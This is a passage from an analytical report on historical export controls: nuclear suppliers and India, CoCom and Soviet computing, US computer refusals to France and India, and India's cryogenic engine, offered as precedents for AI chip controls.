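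The suppliers had plenty of warning that India might test a nuclear device. The United States told India in 1970 that it would not accept any nuclear explosion as a peaceful use, according to *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), a State Department cable from the day of the test. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, gave India a similar message. In 1972 Canadian officials estimated that India could make a device in less than a year, and the US embassy in Ottawa thought that pressure on India would only make a test more likely.

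Prime Minister Indira Gandhi authorised work on a device in September 1972. Atomic Archive's *The Peaceful Explosion* describes a team of only about 75 scientists and engineers. They exploded the device in the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974, twenty months after the authorisation and almost fourteen years after CIRUS started up.

The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) includes papers in which American analysts considered, before India's nuclear test, why it might conduct one. The papers mention domestic politics and worries about China and Pakistan, and one suggests that the strongest incentive may be the status of a nuclear power. Refusals of technology are not among these motives. The analysts saw the threat of denial as a reason not to test, since they expected India to worry about losing foreign assistance, but India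 tested anyway.

### India after the cut-off

Canada stopped supplying reactor fuel and equipment after the test and formally ended nuclear cooperation in 1976. It could not take back CIRUS, which could still make plutonium until it shut down in 2010.

The test also led exporters to coordinate. When Canada's foreign minister discussed it with Kissinger, by then secretary of state, Kissinger admitted that American safeguards had also been "lousy", according to a record published by the Wilson Center. His advisers proposed either a large public conference or a discreet meeting of the most advanced nuclear suppliers, and he chose the meeting. France was essential because it sold reactors and had not signed the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states had renounced nuclear weapons. President Giscard d'Estaing agreed to join after meeting President Ford in Martinique in late 1974.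 The suppliers met in London from 1975 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

For its first eighteen years, the group had weak rules, and denial depended largely on each member's own decisions. National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) says that France helped shape the guidelines "on lowest common denominator basis". According to Goldschmidt, France held that suppliers should be cautious with enrichment and reprocessing, the two most sensitive technologies, and require safeguards, but that an outright ban would be unfair. A member could still sell India a reactor if India accepted inspections of that reactor. In 1992 the group began requiring buyers to accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities, which India would not do.

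When Canada withdrew, the Soviet Union sold India nuclear technology, but only under safeguards. French industry built two heavy-water plants for India under a 1971 agreement, so the inputs for India's own reactors also came partly from abroad. David Martin, a researcher critical of Canada's reactor exports, argues that India would probably have had to close its two Rajasthan power reactors without continued Canadian cooperation.

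India based its home-built reactors on a Canadian design. Canada agreed in 1963 to export the 200-megawatt design, before the Canadian reactor it was modelled on had entered service. When Canada pulled out, the second Rajasthan reactor was unfinished, and according to Electricity Forum, India needed another six years to complete it. Indian engineers then built variants of the design at five other sites. They had a foreign blueprint and example to work from and had trained with the supplier, so they started in a much better position than a country trying to invent a reactor.

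The work was slow at first. The first Rajasthan reactor, built with Canadian help, took about eight years. The first reactor at Narora, which India began in 1976, took about fourteen. India had also changed the design and was short of money, so denial does not explain all of the difference. By 2005, still under denial, India had built a reactor more than twice the size at Tarapur in under six years. This looks like the learning by doing that critics of denial expect, although it took about three decades.

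India never met its targets for nuclear capacity. In the 1980s its government planned for 10,000 megawatts by 2000, but reached less than 3,000. Goswami says that India built a full fuel cycle, including enrichment, heavy water and fuel fabrication, but that this took decades and diverted money from other development goals.

Uranium was the hardest problem, because engineers could learn to make heavy water and reactor parts but not ore. India's own ore is poor, and the suppliers' rules blocked most imports. Around 2008 its reactors ran at only about half of their capacity for lack of fuel. In the mid-2010s The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, reported that the country needed around 900 tonnes of uranium a year and imported half of that.

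India did not test another nuclear device until May 1998, when it exploded five and said that one was a hydrogen bomb. Some scientists, including Indians, doubt that it worked fully. Goldschmidt had argued in 1986 that India had no real deterrent, because a single test does not produce a weapon that an army can trust. India probably had usable weapons some years before 1998, but it clearly took much longer than France to get from a demonstration to reliable repeat production. It is hard to say how much of this delay was due to denial, because Indian governments also hesitated for political reasons.

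In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group gave India a waiver that let members sell it civilian nuclear goods, even though India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its military facilities closed to inspectors. In return, India agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspection and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing. Canada signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with India in 2010, and Physics Today's *Canada finalizes deal to allow nuclear fuel exports to India* (2012) reports that the two countries then spent two years arguing over how to supervise the exported fuel. The agreement's text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs as *Co-operation in Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy*, describes both countries as having "comprehensive capabilities in advanced nuclear technologies".

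| | Britain | France | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main refusal | 1946 | 1946 | 1974 |
| First test (demonstration) | 1952 | 1960 | 1974 |
| Years from refusal to first test | 6 | 14 | None: the test came first |
| Hydrogen bomb test | 1957 | 1968 | 1998 (disputed) |

### How much of the Indian programme denial explains

Goswami makes the strongest case for denial as a cause, arguing that the restrictions forced India to build the whole fuel cycle itself. An anecdote from Goldschmidt supports this. In the early 1960s, Guillaumat tried to sell Bhabha a French power reactor that India could have run on its own uranium without inspectors, and warned him that an American one would make India totally dependent on American fuel. Bhabha replied that he preferred "the one we don't pay for", and two months later India bought the American reactor with a forty-year loan at very low interest. India was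 willing to accept dependence when it was cheap, so more cheap offers after 1974 might have kept its own reactor industry small. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023) likewise concludes from a broader review that denial has slowed determined states but rarely stopped them, and has encouraged domestic development.

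The case against crediting denial is that India was already moving towards self-reliance. It had built its own reprocessing plant by the mid-1960s, and by 1971 it had ordered the French heavy-water plants and begun its own reactor near Madras. Denial removed the foreign alternatives, but the programme was already under way. There is almost no case that denial caused the weapons programme, since the first device came before it and the motives were security, status and domestic politics.

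India's nuclear capacity did not grow rapidly after the 2008 waiver, which suggests that denial had not been the main constraint. Imported uranium let existing reactors run at fuller capacity. But The Tribune reported an ambition of 45,000 megawatts by 2032, and India still had less than 9,000 in 2025. Problems at home, including money and a law that made suppliers liable for accidents, must account for much of the shortfall.

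## Soviet computing under the Western embargo

Soviet computing is a closer precedent for AI chips than the French or Indian bomb, because an economy needs computers in large numbers. For about 45 years, the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union built a large computer industry during that time, but it never caught up with theirs. Few people dispute this outline, but they disagree about how much of the gap the embargo caused.

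### How CoCom worked

The United States and its allies ran the embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which they set up in the winter of 1949–50 and disbanded in 1994. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, describe it as a gentlemen's agreement. It had no treaty because some governments preferred not to publicize their discrimination against Soviet trade. The members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s, bringing the total to 17. Delegates met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of banned goods, including computers, telecommunications equipment and machine tools, and each government had to enforce the lists on its own companies.

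Galeev and Sastry write in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that the early embargo lists included typewriters. They add that only the United States restricted what foreign buyers could do with goods after the sale, so someone who bought a listed machine from another country could often resell it to the Soviet Union.

A member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask the others for an exception by arguing that the item no longer mattered militarily or that the buyer was unlikely to use it for military purposes. During the détente of the 1970s, there were thousands of exceptions each year, many of them requested by the United States. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped them build more accurate missiles.

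Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, report that the Commerce Department denied less than 5% of the applications it received in 1978 for exports to the Soviet Union. That figure probably understates how restrictive the embargo was, since companies seldom apply for a licence they expect the government to refuse.

In 1976 a Defense Department task force led by J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments argued that the lists were aimed at the wrong things. The Bucy Report stated that "technology is not science and it is not products" and defined it as the know-how needed to design and manufacture a product. A country that buys a computer factory and the training to run it can make thousands of computers, so the task force wanted the tightest controls on design and manufacturing know-how. According to Levin and colleagues, it wanted to preserve American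 lead time, the number of years by which the US stayed ahead in a critical field, and did not expect to stop Soviet progress altogether.

The Bucy Report argued that even ordinary commercial use of computers increased the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. The Pentagon followed up with a list of critical technologies in fifteen broad areas. In practice the list widened the controls, because making civilian chips takes much the same know-how as making military ones. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States pressed its allies to restrict personal computers as well.

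### From original designs to copies of IBM

Soviet engineers built their first computers with little help from the West. Sergei Lebedev's team had one running in Kyiv by 1951. Lebedev later headed a Moscow institute that designed the BESM-6, an original machine that went into production in the late 1960s and could do about a million operations a second. Soviet scientists used it for many years. But the country had many design institutes, and programs written for one institute's computers usually would not run on another's.

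IBM solved the same problem with its System/360, a family of large and small computers, announced in 1964, that could all run the same programs. Soviet planners decided to copy it, but the date of their decision is uncertain. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, says that a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had leaked the decision about ten years earlier, while the official history dates it to December 1969. A 1966 preparatory report by Lebedev's institute mentioned IBM's series with approval, according to computer-museum.ru. Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland joined the project in 1969. They called the new family the Unified System (ES, from its Russian initials), also known as Ryad.

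The embargo does not seem to have forced the Soviet Union to base its Ryad computers on the IBM 360. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) attributes the choice to IBM's proven success, which removed much of the risk, and to the huge stock of software already written for the 360. Much of the information was also easy to get, because IBM had made a lot of it public and the Soviet Union legally owned some IBM computers, which entitled it to take part in IBM's main user group. The CIA concluded that documents, some open and some proprietary, had helped the designers more than captured hardware had.

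Copying was slow. The CIA found signs that engineers had tried to use IBM's microcode, the lowest level of instructions, in the ES-1020, although their circuits ran at different speeds from IBM's. The first machines failed, and programmers had to rewrite the microcode. For the larger ES-1050, the designers chose circuit boards with twelve layers, although American companies rarely used more than four for similar circuits. The circuits ran very hot, and for long periods after installation some of these computers barely worked. Western experts judged that the Soviets and their partners took about as long to duplicate IBM's operating systems as IBM took to write them. The copies kept IBM's English commands, so some operators worked with a dictionary beside them.

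The first ES computers went into production in 1972, seven or eight years after IBM's System/360. By then IBM had replaced the 360 with the System/370. The Soviets were shipping their counterpart to the 370 by late 1979, but it lacked the 370's most important feature, virtual memory, which lets a program use more memory than the computer physically has. The CIA estimated that the Soviet bloc had been about seven years behind in general-purpose computers in the mid-1970s. It predicted that in the late 1980s the bloc would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, a lag of roughly fifteen years.

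East Germany did better with the same plans. Its ES-1040 could run an unmodified IBM operating system, whereas Hungarian engineers failed to run an IBM program on the Soviet ES-1020. The ES-1040 was also somewhat faster than its nearest IBM equivalent, the 360/50, though it came out almost a decade later. The CIA attributed East Germany's success to its skill in precision manufacturing and its easy access to Western technology, particularly through West Germany.

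### Copying chips

The Soviets copied chips as well as whole computers. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) traces most Soviet integrated circuits to a Western original. One processor, the KR580IK80A, even took part of its name from Intel's 8080A. The copies were rarely exact, because Soviet factories could not carry out every step of the American process. For example, the first Soviet diagrams for a family of circuits copied from Texas Instruments were identical to the American ones. Later versions had an extra transistor, probably because the factories had not mastered the gold treatment that American companies used to make the circuits switch quickly.

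The table compares the dates of some originals and copies. The Soviet dates come mostly from the 1980 report and the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985).

| Original | Year | Copy | Year | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM System/360 | 1964–65 | First ES computers | 1972 | 7–8 |
| IBM System/370 | 1970–71 | Second ES generation | about 1979 | 8–9 |
| Intel 8080 | 1974 | K580 | 1978 | 4 |
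| AMD 2901 | 1975 | K1804 | 1981 | 6 |
| Motorola 10800 | 1975 | K1800 | 1982 | 7 |
| Intel 8085 | 1976 | Name unknown | 1983 | 7 |
| Intel 8086 | 1978 | K1810 | 1983 | 5–6 |
| Intel 8088 | 1979 | Name unknown | 1983 | 4 |

The Soviet lag in mainframes grew slightly. The lag in microprocessors rose and then fell, with no clear trend, and was usually shorter than for mainframes. This may be because a chip is a smaller thing to copy than a computer with all its software. The Pentagon expected copying to get harder because engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections in the newer chips and then master a more complex production process.

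Dates of first production also make the Soviet industry look stronger than it was, because they ignore quantity. Companies in the non-communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA, working from fragmentary information, suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, or about 60,000 to 600,000. Small volumes also slowed the industry's learning, because Soviet factories had far fewer defective chips to learn from. American manufacturers said that mass production let them quickly find which steps were causing defects.

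By the levels of capability used for other technologies, the Soviet Union had moved well beyond demonstration to repeat production of computers, chips and most of what goes with them, but it never came near competitive scale. The CIA thought the country had enough computers for high-priority military and civilian projects that needed only a few, while other users, including Soviet allies, faced shortages and delays. A government that cares mainly about weapons may find that acceptable.

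The Soviet chip industry was less independent than it looked. The Office of the Secretary of Defense reported that the Soviets acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment between the early 1970s and the early 1980s. According to an undated CIA text, Zelenograd, the Soviet equivalent of Silicon Valley, got its equipment "literally from scratch" from the West. The Soviet Union may therefore never have become able to make its 1980s chips independently.

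### How the goods got through

The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) describes how the Soviets bought large quantities of chip technology legally over ten years and filled the gaps illegally. The KGB had set up a directorate for illegal acquisition in 1963, and by the early 1980s about a thousand of its officers were stealing foreign technology around the world.

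Soviet weapons designers could request particular Western machines or documents through their ministries, sometimes naming the American company that had them. Each year a commission set priorities among the requests and allocated money. The Office of the Secretary of Defense says the collectors met about a third of the requests each year. It also describes a separate programme for buying production equipment in bulk, often through private dealers. One dealer, the West German Richard Mueller, at one time used more than 75 companies as cover. In 1983 he tried to send seven American VAX computers to the Soviet Union through South Africa and West Germany, but the Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment.

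In the best-known leak, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned firm, sold the Soviets computer-controlled milling machines in the early 1980s, despite a CoCom ban. A Leningrad shipyard used them to make quieter propellers, which made Soviet submarines harder for NATO to track. Galeev and Sastry say that the Japanese paperwork listed the machines as older, permitted models, and the Norwegian paperwork listed spare parts for a civilian plant. The suppliers kept updating the software at the Soviet site until 1984, providing after-sales support that buyers of smuggled equipment usually lack.

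Toshiba had turned the Soviets down before. According to Lind and Mastanduno, it changed its mind when it learned that French companies were already selling them similar equipment. This illustrates how one member's lapse can undo an informal agreement. Washington punished both companies for the sale, which was worth $17 million. Some in the US put the damage at $30 billion, but Merton, in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, points out that this figure rested mostly on the assumption that the US would have to replace its entire nuclear submarine fleet.

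### How far behind were they?

American agencies repeatedly estimated the gap, but their estimates disagree. The Office of the Secretary of Defense says illegal equipment purchases had helped cut the Western lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985. The undated CIA text gives similar figures, with the lead falling from ten years to about five. But Merton cites a 1986 CIA report that put the Soviet semiconductor industry eight to nine years behind.

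Different methods probably explain some of the difference between the estimates. In its 1985 report on computers, the CIA compared the dates when each country first delivered products that did the same job. By this measure, the United States led by at least three years in internal memory, four to six in microprocessors and about ten in magnetic disks. The analysts added that the lead would be at least several years longer if they could account for quantity and quality. An estimate for the whole semiconductor industry presumably reflects both to some extent. If so, estimates of a five-year gap for the best product and an eight- or nine-year gap for the industry could both be right.

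These figures measure the gap, not how much the embargo contributed to it. Estimates of that effect are much rarer and less certain. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export controls, wrote in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. He was judging a policy he had helped to run, and "contributed" could mean most of those years or only a few months. The economist Philip Hanson, whose 1981 book on Soviet trade Lind and Mastanduno call authoritative, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it helped to delay them. The 1986 CIA report said only that controls were "possibly" a factor in the semiconductor gap and blamed Soviet management more.

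In 1982 the CIA found that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in the military use of chips. This is indirect evidence that the embargo slowed them, since getting around the controls could only have sped them up if the controls were holding them back.

### The embargo or the Soviet system

Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union "was thwarted less by CoCom than by itself". In their view, it obtained much of the technology it needed but could not absorb it or spread it through the economy. They do not see this failing in China. Soviet managers who stopped production to install something new risked missing their quotas and gained little if it worked. Good ideas in the military sector rarely reached civilian factories. Hanson recorded a case in which the managers of a chemical plant made British suppliers replace the operating instruction "open valve A"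 with one telling the operator to use both hands and turn the valve three times counterclockwise.

The strongest evidence on this side comes from cases where the embargo did not apply. In the 1970s a Japanese company built the Soviets a complete factory in Yerevan for plated-wire computer memory, which stores data on magnetically coated wires, and supplied enough documentation for them to build more. The plant could make 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, under 5% of capacity. The CIA attributes this to poor Soviet metals rather than the Japanese equipment. The Japanese company stopped making this kind of memory the same year it handed over the plant. Similarly, Merton mentions that Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, yet a 1975 survey found that 85% of design offices were still copying drawings by hand.

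The CIA's 1985 list of reasons for the Soviet computer gap includes rigid planning, secrecy, quotas, weak incentives, quarrels between ministries and officials' fear that computers would loosen their control of information, but it does not include export controls.

Galeev and Sastry, by contrast, write that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", despite poor enforcement. However, they also describe a Soviet system that wasted what it got. A truck factory, a weapons plant, the state travel agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all bid against each other for the same IBM computer. Their account therefore differs from Lind and Mastanduno's more in its conclusion than in its facts, and they do not estimate what the Soviets would have achieved with unrestricted access.

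The chipmaking equipment provides a better argument for the controls. By the Pentagon's figures, the gap in microelectronics fell by more than half in the decade when 2,500 Western machines arrived, which suggests that a lack of equipment, and not only bad management, had been holding the industry back. The main weakness of this argument is that the figures come from the Pentagon, which wanted tighter controls and so had reason to stress how much the leaks had helped. The CIA's 1986 estimate of an eight-to-nine-year gap would imply a much smaller improvement.

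Levin and colleagues compare the period after the US relaxed its controls in 1969 with the period after it tightened them again about ten years later. The gap did not close in either period, and they conclude that internal failures mattered more than the controls. But the gap could have narrowed or widened without closing, and the effects of a new factory may take years to show. The two periods also differed less than the change in policy suggests, because some controls remained during détente and smuggling continued after it.

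East Germany had a planned economy and was under the same embargo, but it built better computers than the Soviet Union from the same IBM designs. Planning and the embargo therefore cannot explain all of the Soviet difficulties. East Germany's manufacturing skills probably made it better able to absorb foreign technology. But it also had better access to Western technology, so here too we cannot tell how much of its advantage came from skill and how much from access.

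The embargo and the Soviet system also made each other's effects worse. Soviet chip designers lacked good computer-aided design tools, partly because the country lacked good computers. A Western company that needed a testing machine could order one the next week, while a Soviet factory had to get one through central planning or espionage. Controls on test equipment would have hurt any country, but they hurt most where no other domestic supplier could replace the imports. It may not make sense to attribute some years of the gap to the embargo and others to the system, since the size of each effect depended on the other.

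It is hard to say whether denial created the Soviet computer industry. Soviet computing began at about the same time as CoCom, and a superpower planning for nuclear war would surely have built computers anyway. Under free trade the industry might have been smaller, because the Soviets were willing to buy when they could. In the 1970s they tried to get a blanket licence for the software of IBM's newer machines. The embargo may therefore have kept some Soviet factories in business that could not have survived competition from IBM, but four decades in a protected market did not make them good enough to compete.

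## French computers, Indian supercomputers and Indian rocket engines

CoCom withheld whole categories of goods from a hostile superpower. Governments have also refused single products to friendly or non-aligned states, which could still buy almost everything else. The United States refused to sell France its most powerful computers in the 1960s and refused India a supercomputer in the 1980s. In 1993 it persuaded Russia not to teach India how to make a rocket engine. India built its own supercomputer within a few years but took two decades to build the engine. France's national computer programme never produced a rival to the American machines it had been refused.

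### The computers France could not buy

Weapons designers use fast computers to simulate explosions. In 1964 the fastest computer in the world was the new 6600 from the American company Control Data. France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, wanted one, along with a large IBM machine. According to *Les supercalculateurs* (Mounier-Kuhn, 2013), the French firm SEA had already built two large computers called Dorothée, one for a naval works and one for a missile laboratory.

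The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294*, from April 1964, barred American agencies from helping the French nuclear force, even unintentionally. Secretary of State Dean Rusk wrote in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant* that the policy also required care not to deny France anything harmless. Late that year he urged the White House to sell France 63 kilograms of uranium-235 under an existing agreement. He was undecided about two computer sales because he was unsure whether blocking them would hinder the French nuclear force enough to justify interfering in trade.

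Mounier-Kuhn dates the refusal to May 1965, but it soon narrowed. In October 1966 the American treasury secretary, Henry Fowler, and the French finance minister, Michel Debré, agreed that the civilian side of the CEA could buy the machines but the weapons division could not. The civilian side got a Control Data 6600 in October 1967 and an IBM 360/91 in 1968. The refusal applied to one customer and was hardly an embargo on France, which by 1969 had 148 large computers of all makes, more than any country except the United States.

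### Whether the refusal delayed the hydrogen bomb

In *Will US Export Restrictions Work?* (Project Syndicate, 2025), the economist Barry Eichengreen uses this episode to cast doubt on the American chip controls against China. He argues that France got round the restrictions. IBM won exemptions, information flowed between its American and French plants, and the French used slightly older computers when they could not get the latest. France tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1968, and Eichengreen concludes that the controls "only briefly delayed the geostrategically inevitable".

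He wrongly puts the refusal in 1964, when Rusk was still undecided, and wrongly says that only the United States and the Soviet Union then had hydrogen bombs, though Britain had tested one in 1957. These errors barely weaken his argument. He is probably right that any delay was short, and it may have been close to zero.

The best evidence comes from Pierre Billaud, who ran the laboratory at Limeil, near Paris, that designed French nuclear weapons. Billaud and Journé (2008), in *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb*, blame the delay mainly on the French government. The defence ministry refused to pay for hydrogen bomb research because it wanted simpler weapons sooner. In 1962 de Gaulle seemed fairly relaxed about a first test in 1970. He changed his mind when he realised that China might get there first, and in January 1966 he demanded a test by 1968.

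At that point the scientists already had powerful American computers, including an IBM Stretch, which was about a third as fast as the Control Data 6600, but they lacked a key idea. Once the government had made the bomb a priority, they found it in less than two years. A British physicist then hinted in September 1967 that they were on the right track, which Billaud thinks saved them a month or two.

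Computing power was still scarce at Limeil. In June 1965, a month after Washington refused the licence, the head of the fusion branch asked for all the laboratory's computing power to develop a new simulation program. Billaud turned him down, partly because the laboratory had other work, and eventually removed him. With a 6600, the laboratory might have managed both. Simulations also mattered to the eventual discovery, which began when an engineer noticed a result he could not explain. Faster computers could therefore have led to the bomb somewhat sooner, although nobody can say by how much.

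Billaud has a personal stake in this history. He lost his post in 1966, and much of the article defends the scientists against the politicians who blamed them. But he does not blame a shortage of computers, which would have been a convenient excuse for the scientists. That makes his account more believable on this point.

The evidence fits Eichengreen's point about older computers much better than his point about the exemption. The civilian CEA received its 6600 in October 1967, after the weapons team had chosen its design, so the exemption cannot explain the breakthrough. At most, the new machine could have helped with later calculations, if the weapons team had access to it at all.

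### The Plan Calcul

De Gaulle approved the Plan Calcul, a national programme for the computer industry, in July 1966. Eichengreen puts its planned investment at more than a billion francs over five years, or about €1.5 billion in today's money. The state was to pay half in research subsidies, and companies were to pay the other half with help from subsidised loans and guarantees. The government merged two French firms into a national champion, the Compagnie internationale pour l'informatique (CII).

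The American refusal was only one reason for the plan. In 1964 General Electric had bought control of Machines Bull, the largest French computer maker, and many French politicians feared that American companies would take over the whole industry. The plan's priorities suggest that this fear mattered more than the refusal, since a government concerned mainly with its weapons laboratory would presumably have started with a very large machine. Mounier-Kuhn describes the plan's main goal as a range of medium-sized business computers, while the plans for a very large machine, called P4, stayed vague.

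Britain's government also helped to merge computer companies into a national champion, ICL, in 1968, without any comparable American refusal. France might well have done something similar even if Washington had granted the licences.

CII began by making and selling, under licence, a computer designed by an American company, Scientific Data Systems. Its own most powerful model, the Iris 80, came out in the early 1970s and sold about a hundred units. Mounier-Kuhn rates it as comparable to a mid-range member of the IBM family announced in 1964, so it was no substitute for a 6600. CII did much better with a small computer, the Mitra 15, which sold nearly 8,000 units over 14 years.

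The state spent more than $100 million in the first five years and planned to spend more in the next five. CII then joined Siemens of West Germany and Philips of the Netherlands in a European venture called Unidata, which shipped its first computers in 1974. That year France elected as president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, who had opposed the Plan Calcul. Unidata soon collapsed, and in 1976 CII merged into Honeywell-Bull. Bull's sale to Americans had helped to start the plan, and Bull still had an American partner after the merger.

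Eichengreen blames officials who interfered in CII's affairs and let it rely on government orders. The officials also excluded Bull, which had the most expertise, because it was under foreign control. Drawing on the programme's archives, Kuo (2022) similarly concludes in *Plan Calcul* that the government had wanted to avoid running a state arsenal but became CII's funder, entrepreneur and customer.

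Another explanation, more closely related to denial itself, is that the American refusal did not give CII a protected home market. IBM kept selling to French banks, factories and ministries, and in 1971 it held more than half the market in almost every European country. CII got preferential government orders but otherwise had to compete with the world's strongest computer company. The Plan Calcul therefore provides little evidence of what a broad embargo would have done for French industry.

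The weapons division's choice of an American computer shows how little the plan had done for it. Kissinger (1971) told other departments in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that France would have to give special assurances only for the very fastest computers. The ban on machines for weapons design remained. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt (1975) reported in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* that the French had ordered a Control Data 7600, the successor to the 6600, after encouraging signals from Kissinger. Officials were reluctant to license it because the 1964 policy and the Fowler–Debré arrangement were still in force. IBM was also complaining because the government had told it not to pursue the same business.

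Kissinger proposed an exception the following year. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, he admitted that a refusal might slow the French nuclear programme "somewhat" but said it would not stop it. He expected the French would have to combine several less advanced American computers they already owned if they could not get the 7600. He did not mention French computers as an alternative, although the Plan Calcul had begun ten years earlier.

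About forty years after the refusal, a French company did supply the weapons division. In the mid-2000s Bull, by then French again, built it a supercomputer called Tera-10. France still imported the processors, the hardest part, from the American company Intel.

Eichengreen says that the American controls will have proved ineffectual or even counterproductive if China closes the technology gap faster than it otherwise would have. By that test, the French case gives him little support, because there is no sign that the refusal helped France close the gap in large computers. France built its bomb with American computers it already had. DeepSeek, the AI company that is his one piece of evidence about China, has the same limitation, since it trained the models that made it famous on Nvidia chips. Both cases suggest that a refusal can fail to stop a particular project, but neither shows that it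 creates an independent industry.

### India's PARAM computers

In the mid-1980s India asked to buy a Cray X-MP/24, an American supercomputer, mainly to forecast the monsoon. American officials worried that India would use it to design nuclear weapons and missiles. The United States offered a less powerful model instead, the X-MP/14, and India's weather forecasters received one in the late 1980s, though popular accounts often say that the United States refused outright. The United States also turned down a request for a Cray from the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore.

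The Indian government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in 1988 and gave it about three years and 300 million rupees to build a supercomputer. C-DAC completed the PARAM 8000 on schedule in 1991. India later sold a few of these machines abroad.

C-DAC built the PARAM with foreign processors called transputers, which the British company Inmos had designed to work together in large numbers. The PARAM divided its work among dozens or hundreds of these chips, which anyone could buy. A Cray X-MP had one or a few processors that were much faster, but very few companies could make them. The largest version of the PARAM had 256 transputers and a combined peak speed of about a billion calculations a second, higher than that of the Cray India had asked for.

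Peak speed overstates the usual performance of a parallel computer like the PARAM, which reaches that speed only if programmers can divide a problem into equal parts that rarely need to exchange data. Programs written for a Cray needed extensive changes to run well on a PARAM. India's weather forecasters still used a Cray for their main work and later bought more, including one that entered service in 2018.

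India therefore gained a design, the software to make many processors work together, and engineers who knew how to build such systems, but not a chip industry. Later PARAMs used processors from Intel, Sun and IBM, and the PARAM Siddhi-AI of 2020 used chips from AMD and Nvidia. C-DAC has been able to assemble supercomputers for 35 years but has not reached an independence date for their processors.

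Goswami classes supercomputers as a case where suppliers had strong control over the technology but cooperated poorly, so buyers could turn to countries outside the regime. PARAM shows a slightly different weakness, because its transputers came from Britain, a CoCom member and close American ally. They were ordinary commercial chips, and the controls aimed at India covered complete supercomputers. C-DAC was also lucky in its timing, because cheap processors had just become good enough to replace expensive ones for some purposes.

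The refusal probably caused India to set up C-DAC when it did, since the two events were so close together. But the National Aerospace Laboratories in Bangalore already had a small parallel computer, the Flosolver, running in 1986, so India would probably have built parallel machines anyway, with less money and urgency.

### India's cryogenic engine

India had a much harder time with rocket engines. A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, which gives more thrust per kilogram of propellant than other common fuels. India needed one for the upper stage of a new rocket, the GSLV, so it could launch its own heavy communications satellites instead of paying Europe to launch them.

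In January 1991 the Indian space agency, ISRO, agreed to buy two engines from the Soviet agency Glavkosmos, together with the technology to make more. The United States objected that the deal broke the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement among supplier states. Indian officials replied that such engines are poorly suited to weapons because their fuel boils away, so crews cannot keep a missile loaded and ready. The United States imposed sanctions on both agencies in May 1992. Russia, which had inherited the contract and wanted access to the American space market, gave in in July 1993.

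Russia withheld the know-how but supplied seven finished upper stages under a revised contract. The GSLV first flew in April 2001, using one of them. India therefore had the capability well over a decade before it became independent.

ISRO started its own engine project in 1994, modelling the engine closely on the Russian one. It tested the complete stage on the ground for its full burn time in November 2007. On the first flight, in April 2010, a fuel pump stopped soon after ignition and the rocket fell into the sea. Another GSLV, carrying a Russian stage, failed that December. The Indian stage first worked in flight on 5 January 2014, more than twenty years after Russia backed out of the technology transfer.

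Denial explains only part of the time India took to develop its cryogenic engine. In late 1994 police in Kerala arrested Nambi Narayanan, who led the cryogenic project, on spying charges that federal investigators later found to be false. ISRO could also fly with the Russian stages, which made the Indian engine less urgent.

An earlier engine suggests how long the work might have taken with foreign help. In 1974 France agreed to share the technology of its Viking engine, and Indian engineers worked alongside the French to learn it. India first tested its own version eleven years later, in 1985. Viking burned fuels that stay liquid at ordinary temperatures, which made it easier to build than a cryogenic engine. If the Russians had taught India everything they knew, ISRO might have saved several years on the cryogenic engine, but it would probably still have needed about a decade.

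Goswami cites India's space programme as evidence that alternatives developed under constraint can eventually outperform established products. The 2014 engine does not show this, since it roughly matched a Soviet design from the 1960s. India's next cryogenic engine, the CE-20, is better evidence for the benefits of denial. It is larger, depends less on the Russian design, and worked on its first flight in 2017. ISRO had apparently learned a great deal from the first engine, though reaching that point took more than twenty years.

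### Why assembling is quicker than mastering a component

| | French computers | PARAM | Indian cryogenic engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1965 | Late 1980s | 1993 |
| First comparable home product | None under the Plan Calcul | 1991 | 2014 |
| Lag | More than 10 years | About 3–5 years | Over 20 years |
| Level reached | Repeat production of smaller computers | Repeat production | Demonstration in 2014, repeat production since |
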